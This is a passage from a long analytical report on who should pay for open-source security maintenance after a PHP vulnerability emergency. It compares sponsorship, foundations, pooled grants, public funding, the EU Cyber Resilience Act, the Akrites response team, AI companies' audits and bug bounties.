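A company can give PHP money today, but very few people already understand the engine well enough to judge a difficult fix. The flaws at issue were in a part of PHP that researchers had been attacking since 2004. A new developer needs time to learn such old code, and the experts best able to teach it have too little time. At curl, newcomers have already added to the work Stenberg has to check.

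The PHP Foundation, for example, hired Daubois partly for a deep knowledge of PHP's core. This usefully moved some of an existing expert's time to security, but it did not increase the number of people who understand the code.

Supporters of funding can reply that projects train and keep such people by paying them steadily. Developers learn a complicated program by working on it for years, which most cannot do without an income. *PHP Foundation 2025* (2026), a summary of the Foundation's annual report, credits the Foundation's developers with 2,929 changes in 2025, or 42% of the work on PHP's core. The number of changes is a crude measure of knowledge, but people who do so much of the work are bound to learn the code.

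Money can also make a project easier to learn. The PHP Foundation plans to fund guides for new contributors and an update of the book that explains how PHP works internally (*Integrating Community Feedback into Foundation Strategy Part 2*, 2026). Better documentation would let newcomers answer more of their own questions without interrupting an expert.

Much of the recent security money is too short-term for this. When The PHP Foundation (2026) announced its new security team in May, the Alpha-Omega grant covered one full-time position for six months. The same grant pays for Scherzer's temporary job, according to Barron. The foundation said in *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that it wanted to keep the team going well beyond the grant. Six months is long enough to scan code and work through old reports, but it is a short time to master PHP's engine, and anyone who does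 may have to leave when the money runs out.

The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenSSL's growth since Heartbleed fits the argument, but one project cannot show how many maintainers of other projects would stay if they had a secure income. Domenech Burin's study found no growth in the number of contributors, but it did not test whether existing contributors were more likely to stay.

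The objection is strongest over the next few months, but the reply is more convincing over the next several years. In the meantime, a project can free up its current experts' time by paying other people to do their simpler tasks, as PHP did when it hired Scherzer.

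## Who should pay, and why most users of open source do not

Over a few years, steady funding can keep the people who know a project's code and help train more. Quintin wants corporations to provide it, since their products could not exist without open-source software. But depending on something free does not in itself create a duty to pay for it, so a further argument is needed, which could be about fairness, companies' own interests or the harm that some companies cause. The choice of argument affects who should pay and how much.

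### Fairness

The fairness argument is that companies that profit from other people's work should help sustain it. Almost every company that makes software would then owe something. *Open-Source Security* (Sharma 2022), a law professor's article, cites an industry study that found open-source code in 97% of software and reported that it made up 78% of the code examined.

One objection to expecting companies to pay is that maintainers chose licenses that let anyone use their code for free, so a company that follows those terms has broken no promise. In response to an essay that called open source broken, a commentary on the technology site OSnews says open source is working exactly as intended.

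That reply would defeat an accusation of theft, but something can be legal and still unfair. The companies that contribute have the strongest complaint, because their competitors sell products built on the same code without sharing the cost.

Fairness is less useful for deciding how much each user should pay. Facebook and a bakery with a small website may both depend on PHP. A fair share could be based on revenue, the number of servers or the amount of help a company asks for. It might also take into account that some companies have already given away a lot of their own code.

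The licenses also limit what companies can expect. Howison Lab's course notes, *Cybersecurity and Open Source Software*, point out that they exclude product liability, as other software licenses do. A company that pays nothing generally has no right to a fix by any particular date. If it needs that right, it has a practical reason to pay, whatever it thinks about fairness.

### Self-interest and the free-rider problem

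The argument from self-interest is that an outage costs more than upkeep. This can be true for companies as a group without giving any single company a reason to pay.

Suppose 100 companies use the same open-source program, and keeping it secure would cost $300,000 a year. This work would lower each company's yearly risk of a $200,000 outage by five percentage points, which is worth $10,000 a year to each. Together they would gain $1 million a year, more than three times the cost. Suppose also that paying part of the cost buys a proportional part of the work.

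| What happens | One company pays | Its benefit | Its net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It pays the whole cost alone | $300,000 | $10,000 | −$290,000 |
| All 100 companies pay equally | $3,000 | $10,000 | +$7,000 |
| The other 99 pay and it does not | $0 | $9,900 | +$9,900 |

If all 100 companies pay, each comes out $7,000 ahead. But a company that lets the other 99 pay does even better, because it saves $3,000 and loses only $100 of protection. The remaining $9,900 of benefit from its payment would have gone to the others. If every company reasons this way, nobody pays and each misses out on the $7,000 gain.

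Economists call this the free-rider problem. It arises because an open-source license guarantees that everyone can use the improved program, including companies that gave nothing. Sharma adds a psychological cause, the bystander effect, in which people feel less responsible for acting when many others could.

Some companies also have more ordinary reasons for not paying. They may not know which projects they use. According to Sharma, even the largest technology companies took weeks after Log4Shell to find out where they were vulnerable. Paying an individual can also be difficult. One commenter on *Securing Open-Source Software* (Schneier, 2022) says that tax rules often force a developer to set up a business before being paid. The comment is based mainly on Britain, and a company can avoid the problem by paying a foundation.

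Self-interest is sometimes enough to make a company pay. A company with $400,000 at stake would gain $100,000 by paying for all the work itself, even if the other 99 paid nothing. This may help explain why a few very large companies provide so much of the money for open-source security.

A company may also pay for something that others do not get. During curl's July pause, for example, customers with support contracts could still report emergencies. A company that lends an engineer to a project gets back someone who knows the code.

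Finally, a payment makes sense if it decides whether the work happens. If the work could start only with the full $300,000 and the others had already promised $297,000, the last company would gain $10,000 by adding $3,000. Companies are rarely in that position unless somebody organizes the promises.

### The limits of a moral appeal

In the example, a company that pays its share is $2,900 worse off than if it had let the others pay. A moral appeal can succeed if the company values its conscience or reputation at more than $2,900. Many companies give to open source though no law requires it, so such appeals are not hopeless.

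But reputation only helps if outsiders can tell which companies have paid. Quintin's appeal names no company and sets no amount, so nobody can identify a company that has failed to meet it. Because the appeal addresses corporations in general, it also encourages each one to wait for the others to pay.

Some people who raise money for open source doubt that goodwill will be enough. A post from Alpha-Omega calls the security of the digital world "more weight than goodwill can bear". Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) reports that Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board told Politico Europe he was a bit pessimistic and worried that people would not care enough to act. Their view matches the arithmetic, although both organizations depend on donors and so have reasons to sound worried.

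An appeal like Quintin's could still help indirectly, by persuading voters and lawmakers that the problem is real. Taxes and laws can change a company's incentives, which persuasion alone usually can't do.

### Responsibility for harm

A separate argument applies to AI companies, because their tools create much of the new work. Although people can copy code without limit, maintainers have limited time. In Stenberg's example of the AI scan, checking the findings would have cost about 400 times as much as producing them. The person who runs such a scan pays only to produce the findings and leaves the cost of checking them to somebody else.

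Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have contributed to $12.5 million in security grants. The headline of It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* describes the money as going toward a problem that the companies' tools helped create. Asking companies to pay for a problem they helped create has a practical advantage over an appeal to fairness, because it concerns a few rich companies that the public can name and watch.

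How much responsibility the sender of a report bears depends on whether the report is accurate. A false report wastes a maintainer's time, but an accurate one reveals a danger that already existed, and people do not normally owe compensation for a true warning. Nearly all the findings Anthropic sent to curl in November described real problems.

A better version of the argument is that AI has made repairs more urgent. The same kinds of models can help attackers, so a maintainer can no longer safely postpone fixing an obscure flaw. For example, the AI companies did not introduce the PHP memory flaw, but their products helped make its postponed repair an emergency.

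Assigning the cost would be difficult because many reports come from independent researchers, and the developers of models that anyone can download may not know who uses them. AI companies could also meet part of their responsibility by creating less work for maintainers, for example by checking findings before sending them and including tested fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said when the grants were announced that money alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed help sorting and processing the reports.

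### Public money

A tax solves the free-rider problem by making every company pay. If a government collected $3,000 from each of the 100 companies and spent it on the program, each would come out $7,000 ahead. Sharma compares open source to roads and bridges, which everyone needs and taxes fund.

Mike Milinkovich of the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects from Europe, makes a similar case. In the foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026), he argues that Europe should treat open-source security as shared infrastructure and invest in maintainers, in finding flaws and in testing fixes. He also wants Europe's public institutions to take part directly, so that Europe doesn't rely on companies elsewhere. His foundation could benefit from such spending.

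Hospitals, schools, public offices and nearly everyone who goes online use the same code as profitable companies. This weakens the objection that taxpayers would be covering a cost for those companies. Countries can also free-ride on each other. German taxpayers paid for PHP's 2024 audit, and websites everywhere could use the resulting fixes. A large country may gain enough to pay anyway, while a small one has more reason to wait for others to pay.

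Public money can also bring conditions. The commenter on Schneier's blog who warned about taxes feared that a public institution would put its own growth first, and that fees and accreditation rules would drive out individuals and small organizations. That was speculation, but maintainers do sometimes react strongly to new rules. In 2022, PyPI announced that maintainers of about 3,500 heavily used Python projects would need a second proof of identity when logging in. PyPI is not a government and was not offering them money, but according to Sharma, some maintainers of extremely popular projects threatened to leave over this modest security measure.

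The German agency sets a milder condition in its contracts, under which a project agrees to do specified work. Taxpayers can then check whether the work was done, but a maintainer may need help with unexpected problems, which are hard to describe in a contract.

### Legal duties and the Cyber Resilience Act

Governments can also require companies to deal with insecure components, whether or not any money reaches the maintainers. Sharma favors holding software vendors liable, because they know what their products contain and can find and repair flaws more cheaply than anyone else. Liability would also address companies' failure to install available fixes, which better-paid maintainers cannot prevent. Attackers stole the personal data of nearly 150 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in open-source code, using a hole for which Equifax had not installed the existing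 fix.

However, the law firm Taylor Wessing warns that the risk of being held liable for their code may discourage developers from contributing to open source.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) mostly avoids that danger. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, and places the main duties on the manufacturer. It does not apply to people who contribute code to an open-source project they are not responsible for. The manufacturer's duties also do not apply to a program if nobody makes money from supplying it.

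The law also creates a category called open-source software stewards. According to the European Commission, these are organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. Some foundations qualify, and companies can too, but individual maintainers cannot.

The main duties take effect at different times:

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
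|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Report flaws in their products that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| Manufacturers | Take care that open-source components do not make a product insecure | December 11, 2027 |
| Manufacturers | Tell a component's maintainer about a flaw, fix it in the product and share any fix they have developed | December 11, 2027 |
| Manufacturers | Handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years | December 11, 2027 |
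| Stewards | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws and severe incidents | December 11, 2027 |

Only the first of these duties therefore applies in December 2026. Rules on the bodies that assess products took effect on June 11, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the consultancy noze, but they do not concern maintainers directly.

A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Fermigier (2026) explains in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the duty includes products already on the market. A flaw in a component counts only if the product contains the faulty code and can run it. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and stewards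 face no fines at all.

None of these duties requires anyone to pay a maintainer, and Fermigier lists who will pay as an open question. But the duty to share fixes should weaken the free-rider problem after December 2027. A manufacturer that repairs a component for its own product will have to offer the repair to the project, which can pass it on to everyone. Other manufacturers may still wait for someone else to go first, but their duty to fix their own products limits how long they can wait.

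Until then, the law could make maintainers busier. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) expects manufacturers to ask projects for information and help when they trace an attack to an open-source component. The manufacturer remains responsible and has a short deadline, but answering its questions takes a maintainer's time. Sharma says vendors had already been sending maintainers huge questionnaires about their security practices.

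The law also does not cover most of the businesses in Quintin's example, because it excludes ordinary websites unless they support a product's functions. A shop that took its PHP site offline in October had no duties under the Act for that site. But the maker of a storage device that includes PHP would have had to report a successful attack on the device through the PHP flaws. Separate EU cybersecurity rules cover larger cloud providers.

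*Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), part of the same law, lets the Commission set up voluntary programs for checking whether open-source software meets the security requirements. Manufacturers could eventually pay for these checks, but no such program existed in September 2026, according to Fermigier. One check could serve every manufacturer that uses a component, so each would again have a reason to let another pay for it.

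Under the Act, projects can accept corporate money without automatically becoming manufacturers. Financial support from manufacturers does not in itself make a project commercial, but accepting donations beyond its costs in order to make a profit can. Regular support from companies that build the code into their products can help bring the organization behind a project under the rules for stewards.

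### The risk of corporate capture

A company that pays for a project may gain influence over it. It can fund the features it needs, lend engineers who follow its priorities, or threaten to withdraw money the project has come to depend on. Even without bad intentions, the company with $400,000 at stake in the earlier example would naturally pay for the parts of the program it uses and might not fund the rest.

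Spiegel (2026), a reader who responded to the Japanese translation of Quintin's post, argues that innovation suffers when companies enclose open-source projects. Spiegel calls support for open source only a partial fix, but accepts that people must provide it if there is no alternative.

AI companies could gain unusual influence because they send reports, fund security work and supply tools for handling the reports. PHP's security team, for example, checks some reports with an OpenAI tool. A project that relied on free access to such a tool would be in a weak position if the company began to charge or changed its terms. Projects can still say no, and Stenberg has said curl might reconsider taking part in Anthropic's scans.

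An open license offers some protection against a sponsor's influence, since anyone who objects can copy the code and develop it separately. But the copy also needs maintainers, and the best-qualified people may work for the sponsor. Spreading the cost among many donors makes it easier to refuse any one of them. Separating fundraising from technical decisions also helps. At PHP this separation is incomplete, because the PHP Foundation pays some members of the independent security team.

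Refusing money doesn't make a project safe from outsiders either. In 2024, a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on Linux. A contributor had spent years gaining the overworked maintainer's trust before planting it. An article in The Economist that April called on both governments and technology giants to give more to the nonprofits that support open source (excerpted in Herpig, 2024, *A chilling near-miss shows how today's digital infrastructure is vulnerable*). Having both kinds of donor would also make a project less dependent on either.

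### Whether payment drives out volunteers

Payment could also weaken the motivation of people who work on open source for pleasure or out of duty. A volunteer may enjoy the work less once it becomes a job, or resent doing it for free when a colleague is paid.

The Tidelift trial slightly supports this worry, since many participants were not committed to continuing the security work once the payments ended. But they may never have wanted to do those tasks for free, in which case the payments did not make them less willing.

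The effect of funding depends largely on which work it pays for. For example, paying someone else to sort security reports would leave volunteers more time for the work that attracted them to the project.

Bug bounties, which pay for individual flaws, can attract careless reports, as they did at curl. A salary gives a maintainer no incentive to report flaws that don't exist. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Bug Bounties and FOSS* recommends investing in maintenance as a whole and turning to bounties last.

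## Ways of paying for maintenance

Quintin asks companies for money and people but doesn't say how they should give either. A company that agreed with the EFF could send a maintainer $50, join a foundation, pay into a shared fund or lend an engineer. The choice affects who decides how the money is spent and how much of it reaches the people who write the fixes.

### Direct sponsorship and the Open Source Pledge

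In the simplest method, a company pays a maintainer directly, usually through a service such as GitHub Sponsors, Open Collective or thanks.dev. The company picks the recipient and the amount, and the maintainer normally owes nothing in return.

The Open Source Pledge, which launched in October 2024, sets a minimum payment. According to Open Source Pledge's *Join the Pledge*, a member pays at least $2,000 a year for each full-time developer it employs, counting part-time staff in proportion. The member sends the money directly to maintainers or foundations of its choice and publishes a breakdown of the payments, with a new one due every year to stay a member. Quintin's appeal includes neither a minimum rate nor a published breakdown.

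Under the Open Source Pledge, a company with 14 developers would owe at least $28,000. Gabrielse (2025), in *Keygen continues the Open Source Pledge*, reports that Keygen, a software company with two employees, owed $4,000 for 2025 and paid $9,541.58. Of that, $7,900 went to the game engine Bevy, the programming language Zig, and electron-builder, which packages desktop programs. RSpec, a testing tool for the Ruby language, got $50.77.

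Larger members' bills follow from the payments per developer in Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies*:

| Company | Developers | Minimum owed | Paid in latest report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keygen | 2 | $4,000 | $9,542 |
| Sanity | 73 | $146,000 | $146,000 |
| Sentry | 132 | $264,000 | about $1,000,000 |
| Posit | 160 | $320,000 | about $750,000 |

The list has 37 companies, which together employ about 800 developers and paid $4.6 million in the past year. Most gave more than the minimum, but four companies, Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit, accounted for two-thirds of the money. Posit is the largest member by number of developers. None of the technology giants has joined. A company with 10,000 developers would owe $20 million a year at the minimum rate, more than four times what all the current members paid.

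The Open Source Pledge counts only cash given without conditions. It excludes cloud credits, the salaries of maintainers whom a company employs, and payments to projects the company controls. A sponsor may accept little more in return than a logo placement or an hour or two of consulting. These rules limit a sponsor's power over a project, but they also mean the sponsor can't insist that a particular flaw be fixed. The money can still lead to repairs indirectly if it lets a maintainer cut back on other paid work.

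Direct sponsorship works badly for software that few people notice. A company's developers know which language they write in, but they may never have heard of a small component that another component uses. The Pledge bases a company's payment on its number of developers, which is a poor measure of how much it depends on open source. A hosting firm can run a huge number of PHP sites with a small programming staff, so it would pay little.

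A company that wants a specific service in return for its money can buy a support contract, as some of curl's users do. These contracts give a maintainer a more dependable income than donations, and Zhou thinks open source is moving toward paid, accountable support. But a project can sell contracts only if businesses know they use it and someone has time to provide the support. Maintainers also have to put customers' problems first, though other problems may be more dangerous.

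### Foundations that employ maintainers

A foundation can pool many donations to pay a salary. The PHP Foundation accepts as little as $5 a month from individuals and sells company memberships for $12,000, $24,000 or $100,000 a year. In return, it offers mostly publicity, plus a seat on an advisory board. The foundation decides which developers to pay, but the PHP community makes decisions about the language.

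The PHP Foundation (2026) published these accounts in May:

| | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Donated | $712,484 | $478,767 | $683,550 | $730,534 |
| Received after fees | $622,211 | $418,669 | $600,440 | $645,191 |
| Spent | $133,285 | $275,181 | $635,487 | $784,376 |
| Surplus or deficit | +$488,926 | +$143,488 | −$35,047 | −$139,185 |

About 12% of the donations in 2025 went to fees. Most of the fees went to Open Collective, which handles the Foundation's contracts, payments and tax obligations. The rest went to payment processors.

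The Foundation says it ran the 2025 deficit deliberately, to keep its developers while it built relationships with sponsors, and describes its reserves as healthy. By these accounts, it had about $458,000 left from the money it had received since 2021, enough to cover deficits the size of 2025's for a little over three years. That is some protection against a bad year, but the Foundation has since taken on more contractors and would use up its reserves faster if donations didn't keep pace.

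The PHP Foundation was paying 11 developers at the end of 2025. Even if all its spending that year had gone to them, they would have averaged about $71,000 each, which helps explain why many worked part-time. Barron told Reuters that PHP is "incredibly underfunded", according to The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

Much of this money pays for routine work. The developers sort bug reports, prepare monthly releases, review other people's changes and keep PHP running on different operating systems. One contractor, Shivam Mathur, wrote 95% of the changes to the software that builds PHP for Windows. The Foundation says the Windows version would have no maintainer without this work. So a foundation can pay for a job that nobody else does, but if it can afford only one person for it, the project still depends on that person.

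The Foundation also depends on a few donors. By spring 2026 it had collected $2.9 million, according to Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, together gave about 35% of that. JetBrains also sponsored the executive director's position in 2025. One-time payments made up 65% of the total. Some of those donors may well give again each year, but the Foundation can't plan on it as it can with a subscription. In 2025 it had 536 sponsors, substantially fewer than the year before, although the total they gave went up.

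#### The request to three groups

The Foundation's October appeal went to companies that build on PHP, businesses that host or distribute it, and governments. In *Who Keeps the Web Running?*, Hamerel (2026) describes the appeal as a request to pay in proportion to how much they depend on PHP. Hamerel writes for Les-Tilleuls.coop, a French software cooperative of about 80 people that sponsors the Foundation.

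Companies that build on PHP already provide much of the money. Besides Automattic and JetBrains, the ten largest donor organizations include Craft CMS, which makes website-building software, and Private Packagist and Tideways, which sell tools to PHP developers. These firms work closely enough with PHP to notice when its maintenance suffers. Quintin's examples, Facebook and Etsy, are not among the ten.

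Hosting firms have given less to PHP than their dependence on it would suggest. webhosting.today's *Hosting relies on PHP but rarely pays to support it* (2026) counted 19 active company sponsors of the PHP Foundation in February, of which only three were hosting businesses of any kind: Automattic, GoDaddy and team.blue. The article puts team.blue's contribution at $12,000 a year in one place and at least $24,000 in another. The higher figure matches the price of the Gold membership that team.blue announced.

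According to the same article, dozens of large hosting brands pay nothing. If about 37 more hosting companies bought Gold memberships at $24,000 each, the Foundation would receive as much after fees as it spent in 2025, which could double its work.

The big cloud platforms and Linux distributors are also not among the ten largest donors. The list understates what they give, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have paid into a grant program that supports the Foundation. Distributors also do work that doesn't appear in the Foundation's accounts, such as packaging the October fixes.

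Governments are also large users of open-source software. The PHP Foundation's *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (2026) uses the European Commission as its main example. The Commission runs 770 websites for 44 of its services on Drupal, a PHP program, and the sites receive 700 million visits a year. The Commission contributes by publishing reusable parts of its code, but the only government body among the Foundation's ten largest donors is Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund.

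The request to pay in proportion to dependence is hard to put into practice because it includes no formula for measuring dependence. Acquia, a company that sells services for Drupal, directs 2% of eligible sales made jointly with its partners to the Drupal Association, according to *Issue #8* (2026) of OSS Funded, a newsletter on open-source funding. A payment based on a percentage of sales rises and falls with what a company earns from the software, though the company still decides which sales are eligible.

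A foundation suits a project that is famous enough to attract sponsors, but most projects are too small to support one. Someone also has to spend time on fundraising, and the PHP Foundation planned to bring in a director for that in 2026.

### Pooled grants from Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF

A pooled fund collects money from large donors and chooses which projects to support on their behalf. After Heartbleed in 2014, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, set up such a fund for critical software. OpenSSL, which had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, was among the first projects it supported. The fund planned to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers. OpenSSF later replaced the fund.

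Alpha-Omega, which also belongs to the Linux Foundation, focuses on security. Zhou says it has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million since 2022. That averages roughly $286,000 per grant, enough to employ someone for a year or more.

Two of Alpha-Omega's grants paid for security engineers in the Python community. PyPI had offered two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, since 2019, but few people used it, and nobody had the time or authority to get more people to adopt it. After Alpha-Omega funded Mike Fiedler's job at PyPI, he made it mandatory in stages and ran a large campaign to explain the change. Every package on PyPI now comes from an account with this protection.

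Seth Larson, the other engineer, developed a standard for listing the components inside a Python package, so users can quickly find out whether a new flaw affects them. The work took months of research and meetings during business hours, which a volunteer with a day job could not have attended. Zhou works for Amazon, one of the companies behind the grants, and chose successful examples. The examples still show that grants can pay for someone to spend months on one dull but important problem, which small donations rarely do.

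On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. OpenSSF (2026) describes the grants' purpose broadly, as improving the security, resilience and long-term sustainability of open source.

At Alpha-Omega's average grant size so far, $12.5 million would pay for about 44 grants. That could substantially help the roughly two dozen overloaded projects on Stenberg's list, but it would reach few of the thousands of smaller projects that those and other programs rely on.

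The PHP Foundation used its share of the money, a grant from Alpha-Omega, to set up the Ecosystem Security Team, which works on PHP and the software built around it. The foundation reported that in the first month its engineer, Volker Dusch, asked maintainers what they needed, recruited volunteers and scanned projects for flaws. According to Barnes, in *The PHP Foundation launches an Ecosystem Security Team*, the team also plans to support projects with only a few maintainers and find solutions for those with none.

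A large fund can therefore help small projects by going through an organization that knows them. But scanning also creates work for those projects. If Dusch's team sends a one-person project ten accurate findings, that person has ten more things to fix, unless the team also supplies the patches. The grant lasts only six months, so the team's follow-up help may end before the maintainer has cleared the backlog.

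Greg Kroah-Hartman warned that money alone would not solve the problem. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026), he added that OpenSSF has the resources to give overworked maintainers practical help with the reports.

How well the fund works will depend largely on how it divides its money between grants and direct help with work such as triage. A maintainer who already works every evening gains no time from a grant until it has paid for someone else to do some of the work, so a team that takes over some of the triage helps sooner.

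### Public money through the Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency chooses projects that it considers important to the public and signs contracts with them for specified tasks.

The PHP Foundation had received $214,115 from the Sovereign Tech Agency's Sovereign Tech Fund by spring 2026. The agency describes the work as replacing an outdated system for distributing PHP extensions, strengthening security, improving documentation and developing automated tests. In 2025 it also paid for 530 hours of work on PHP's streams, the part of the language that reads and writes files and network connections. That is about 13 weeks for one full-time developer. The results included better handling of encrypted connections and errors.

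Improving old code in the middle of a widely used program is tedious, and users notice only if something goes wrong, so few companies would choose to sponsor this work for publicity. A public agency can pay for it more easily because it has less need to show customers visible results.

The agency's contracts can be large. According to OSS Funded, KDE, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, will receive €1,285,200 over 2026 and 2027, mainly for reliability and security. That is nearly €643,000 a year. The PHP Foundation received about that many dollars from all its donors in 2025.

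Such a contract gives a project predictable income while it lasts, but someone who has agreed to spend 530 hours on streams can't simply use them to fix a memory flaw found in August. The €50,000 minimum also excludes a maintainer who needs only a few thousand euros, and a project needs someone who can write a proposal and manage the contract.

A single country's agency also can't support all the open-source software the world uses. It depends on a public budget, which a later German government could cut.

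### People, tools and model access

Besides giving money, Les-Tilleuls.coop sets aside paid working time for open-source development, Hamerel says, and its engineers created FrankenPHP, an application server that the PHP project has since adopted. The cooperative also argues that this makes commercial sense because its business relies on the same code. None of the working time would count toward the Open Source Pledge.

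An engineer lent by a company can write patches immediately, and the project does not have to recruit anyone. But a complicated program takes time to learn, so lending someone for a month may take up more of the maintainers' time than it saves. An engineer who stays for years is much more useful, though the employer can always reassign that person.

#### Akrites

Akrites is the largest attempt so far to share such people between projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on June 25 with 19 founding organizations, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Red Hat and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. They promised engineers, security expertise and money. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding.

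Akrites is planned as a shared incident response team for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source programs. Until now, several companies could find the same flaw, send separate reports and write conflicting patches. Akrites is supposed to combine this work and give the maintainer one contact. The fix then goes into the original project on the maintainer's terms. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and fix the latest version itself.

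JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, says maintainers should receive confirmed vulnerabilities with well-tested fixes. Opet also wants to measure success by how many systems have installed a patch, since a patch protects nobody until it is installed. If Akrites worked this way, it would take over confirming reports, finding duplicates, testing patches and coordinating their release, which are among the slowest steps in a maintainer's job. It would also help projects that are too small to apply for grants.

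The promises made at the launch included little detail about how many engineers each member will provide or for how long. A shared team will also have to choose which programs are critical, and its members will care most about the ones they use. Taking over an abandoned package could become a long commitment, since each fix may lead to more reports.

Secrecy may be the hardest part. Akrites needs to tell enough companies about a flaw to prepare a fix, and each wants to protect its own customers first. Four months after the founding, Chainguard, a founding member, released fixed PHP images hours before the agreed time. A single process makes it easier to set rules for such cases, but the members still have to follow them.

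#### Help from AI companies

Calif audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that combines the company's models with outside experts. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cybersecurity work, said at the Akrites launch that the program helps maintainers validate problems and complete fixes. Projects don't have to pay for the audits.

PHP's experience shows the limits of this help. Calif found a working attack in 12 days, but repairing PHP and releasing the fix took ten weeks. OpenAI helped with some of the later work, but the distributors and PHP's own developers did most of it. The PHP Foundation paid some of those developers to work on it full time.

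Anthropic's models have scanned PHP and curl, and OpenAI has searched the Linux kernel. The Linux search would have cost an ordinary customer $1.2 million, about one and a half times what the PHP Foundation spent in 2025, but a project can't use model access to pay a developer.

Other companies offer tools and credits. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that more than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for free use of its main services and security tools, far more than any grant program could pay. GitHub also runs the fund that gives projects training and $10,000 each. The security firm depthfirst has offered selected projects up to $5 million in credits for using its platform to find and fix zero-days.

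Free tools can reach almost anyone, and they save maintainers time in spotting duplicates or testing patches. But the company that provides them decides how long they stay free, and it benefits when its products become part of how important projects work. Credits for more scanning mainly help projects that have time to deal with the results.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, the company or fund behind the program sets the reward, which goes to the researcher who finds the flaw. The maintainer who confirms the report, then writes and releases the patch, usually gets nothing from the program.

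Bounties made more sense when finding flaws was the hard part. The Sovereign Tech Agency's study of bounties, by Ryan Ellis and Jaikrishna Bollampalli of Northeastern University, opens with the Log4j flaw, which developers introduced in 2013 and nobody reported until late 2021. A bounty might persuade a skilled person to look at such code sooner. It also gives someone who finds a dangerous flaw a legal way to earn money from it. Ellis and Bollampalli conclude that bounties can improve open-source security in certain circumstances.

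AI changes the economics of bug bounties by making reports very cheap to produce. Suppose a report costs $5 to produce and a project pays $1,000 for a real flaw. A sender who submits 200 reports breaks even when just one is correct. If a maintainer needs half an hour to dismiss each of the others, the project loses about 100 hours, in addition to paying the $1,000 and having to fix the flaw.

Turso, a database company, offered $1,000 for finding bugs that corrupted data, but ended the program in 2026 after AI-assisted reports and arguments over payment, according to OSS Funded. The company concluded that financial rewards no longer suited the way it accepts outside contributions. The curl project had already closed its bug bounty for similar reasons.

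Better rules can reduce the waste. A program could charge a deposit, or require a working demonstration and a tested patch before it pays. Requiring a patch would at least reward part of the repair. But maintainers would still have to review code from strangers who may know little about the project, and a deposit would deter some honest researchers, especially in poorer countries.

Even a bounty that brings in only valid reports adds to the backlog when a team is short of time. Ellis and Bollampalli, who would add a bounty last, also suggest that bounty funding help support the projects themselves. One way would be to pay both the finder and the maintainers for each confirmed report.

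Prizes for security software have a similar limit. A competition funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency, offered $30.5 million for AI systems that help secure open-source software, nearly two and a half times the March grants. The money goes to the people who build these systems, and maintainers benefit only if the systems save them more time than they take up.

### How the mechanisms compare

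The ratings below are judgments based on the cases above. "Small projects" means projects with one or two maintainers and no organization to raise money for them.

| Mechanism | Steadiness | Reach to small projects | Payment for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sponsorship and the Pledge | Low to medium: companies decide again each year | Possible, but little-known projects get small sums or nothing | The maintainer decides |
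| Support contracts | Fairly high while customers stay | Low | Yes, with customers' problems first |
| Foundation salaries | Medium: depends on a few large donors | Low, unless the foundation also helps related projects | Yes |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF grants | Low to medium: some last only months | Medium, through other organizations | Partly: grants also pay for scans |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Medium: six to 24 months | Low to medium: contracts start at €50,000 | Yes, for tasks in the contract |
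| Akrites | Unproven | Potentially high | Yes, if members send enough engineers |
| AI companies' audits and model access | Low: the company can change its terms | High for basic tools, lower for expert audits | Some, but mostly discovery |
| Bug bounties | Low: one payment per flaw | Low: someone has to fund the reward and check reports | Usually none |

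## How the open-source and security communities responded

Few published replies address the EFF post. Many more people commented on the PHP emergency, and some reached Quintin's conclusion before the post came out or without mentioning it. Their agreement shows the worry was widespread, but they weren't endorsing the EFF's version of it.

### Replies to the EFF post

Goodtech's *L'EFF exige des entreprises qu'elles financent enfin l'open source*, the French report that described the post as an attack on technology giants, appeared on October 27. It says the EFF wants massive funding from multinationals whose stock-market value rests on open-source code, whereas Quintin asks corporations in general and names no amount. The report also changes some facts. Quintin's 13,000 records from 23 days of October became 13,000 in 30 days, and 33 million vulnerable websites became 33 million servers.

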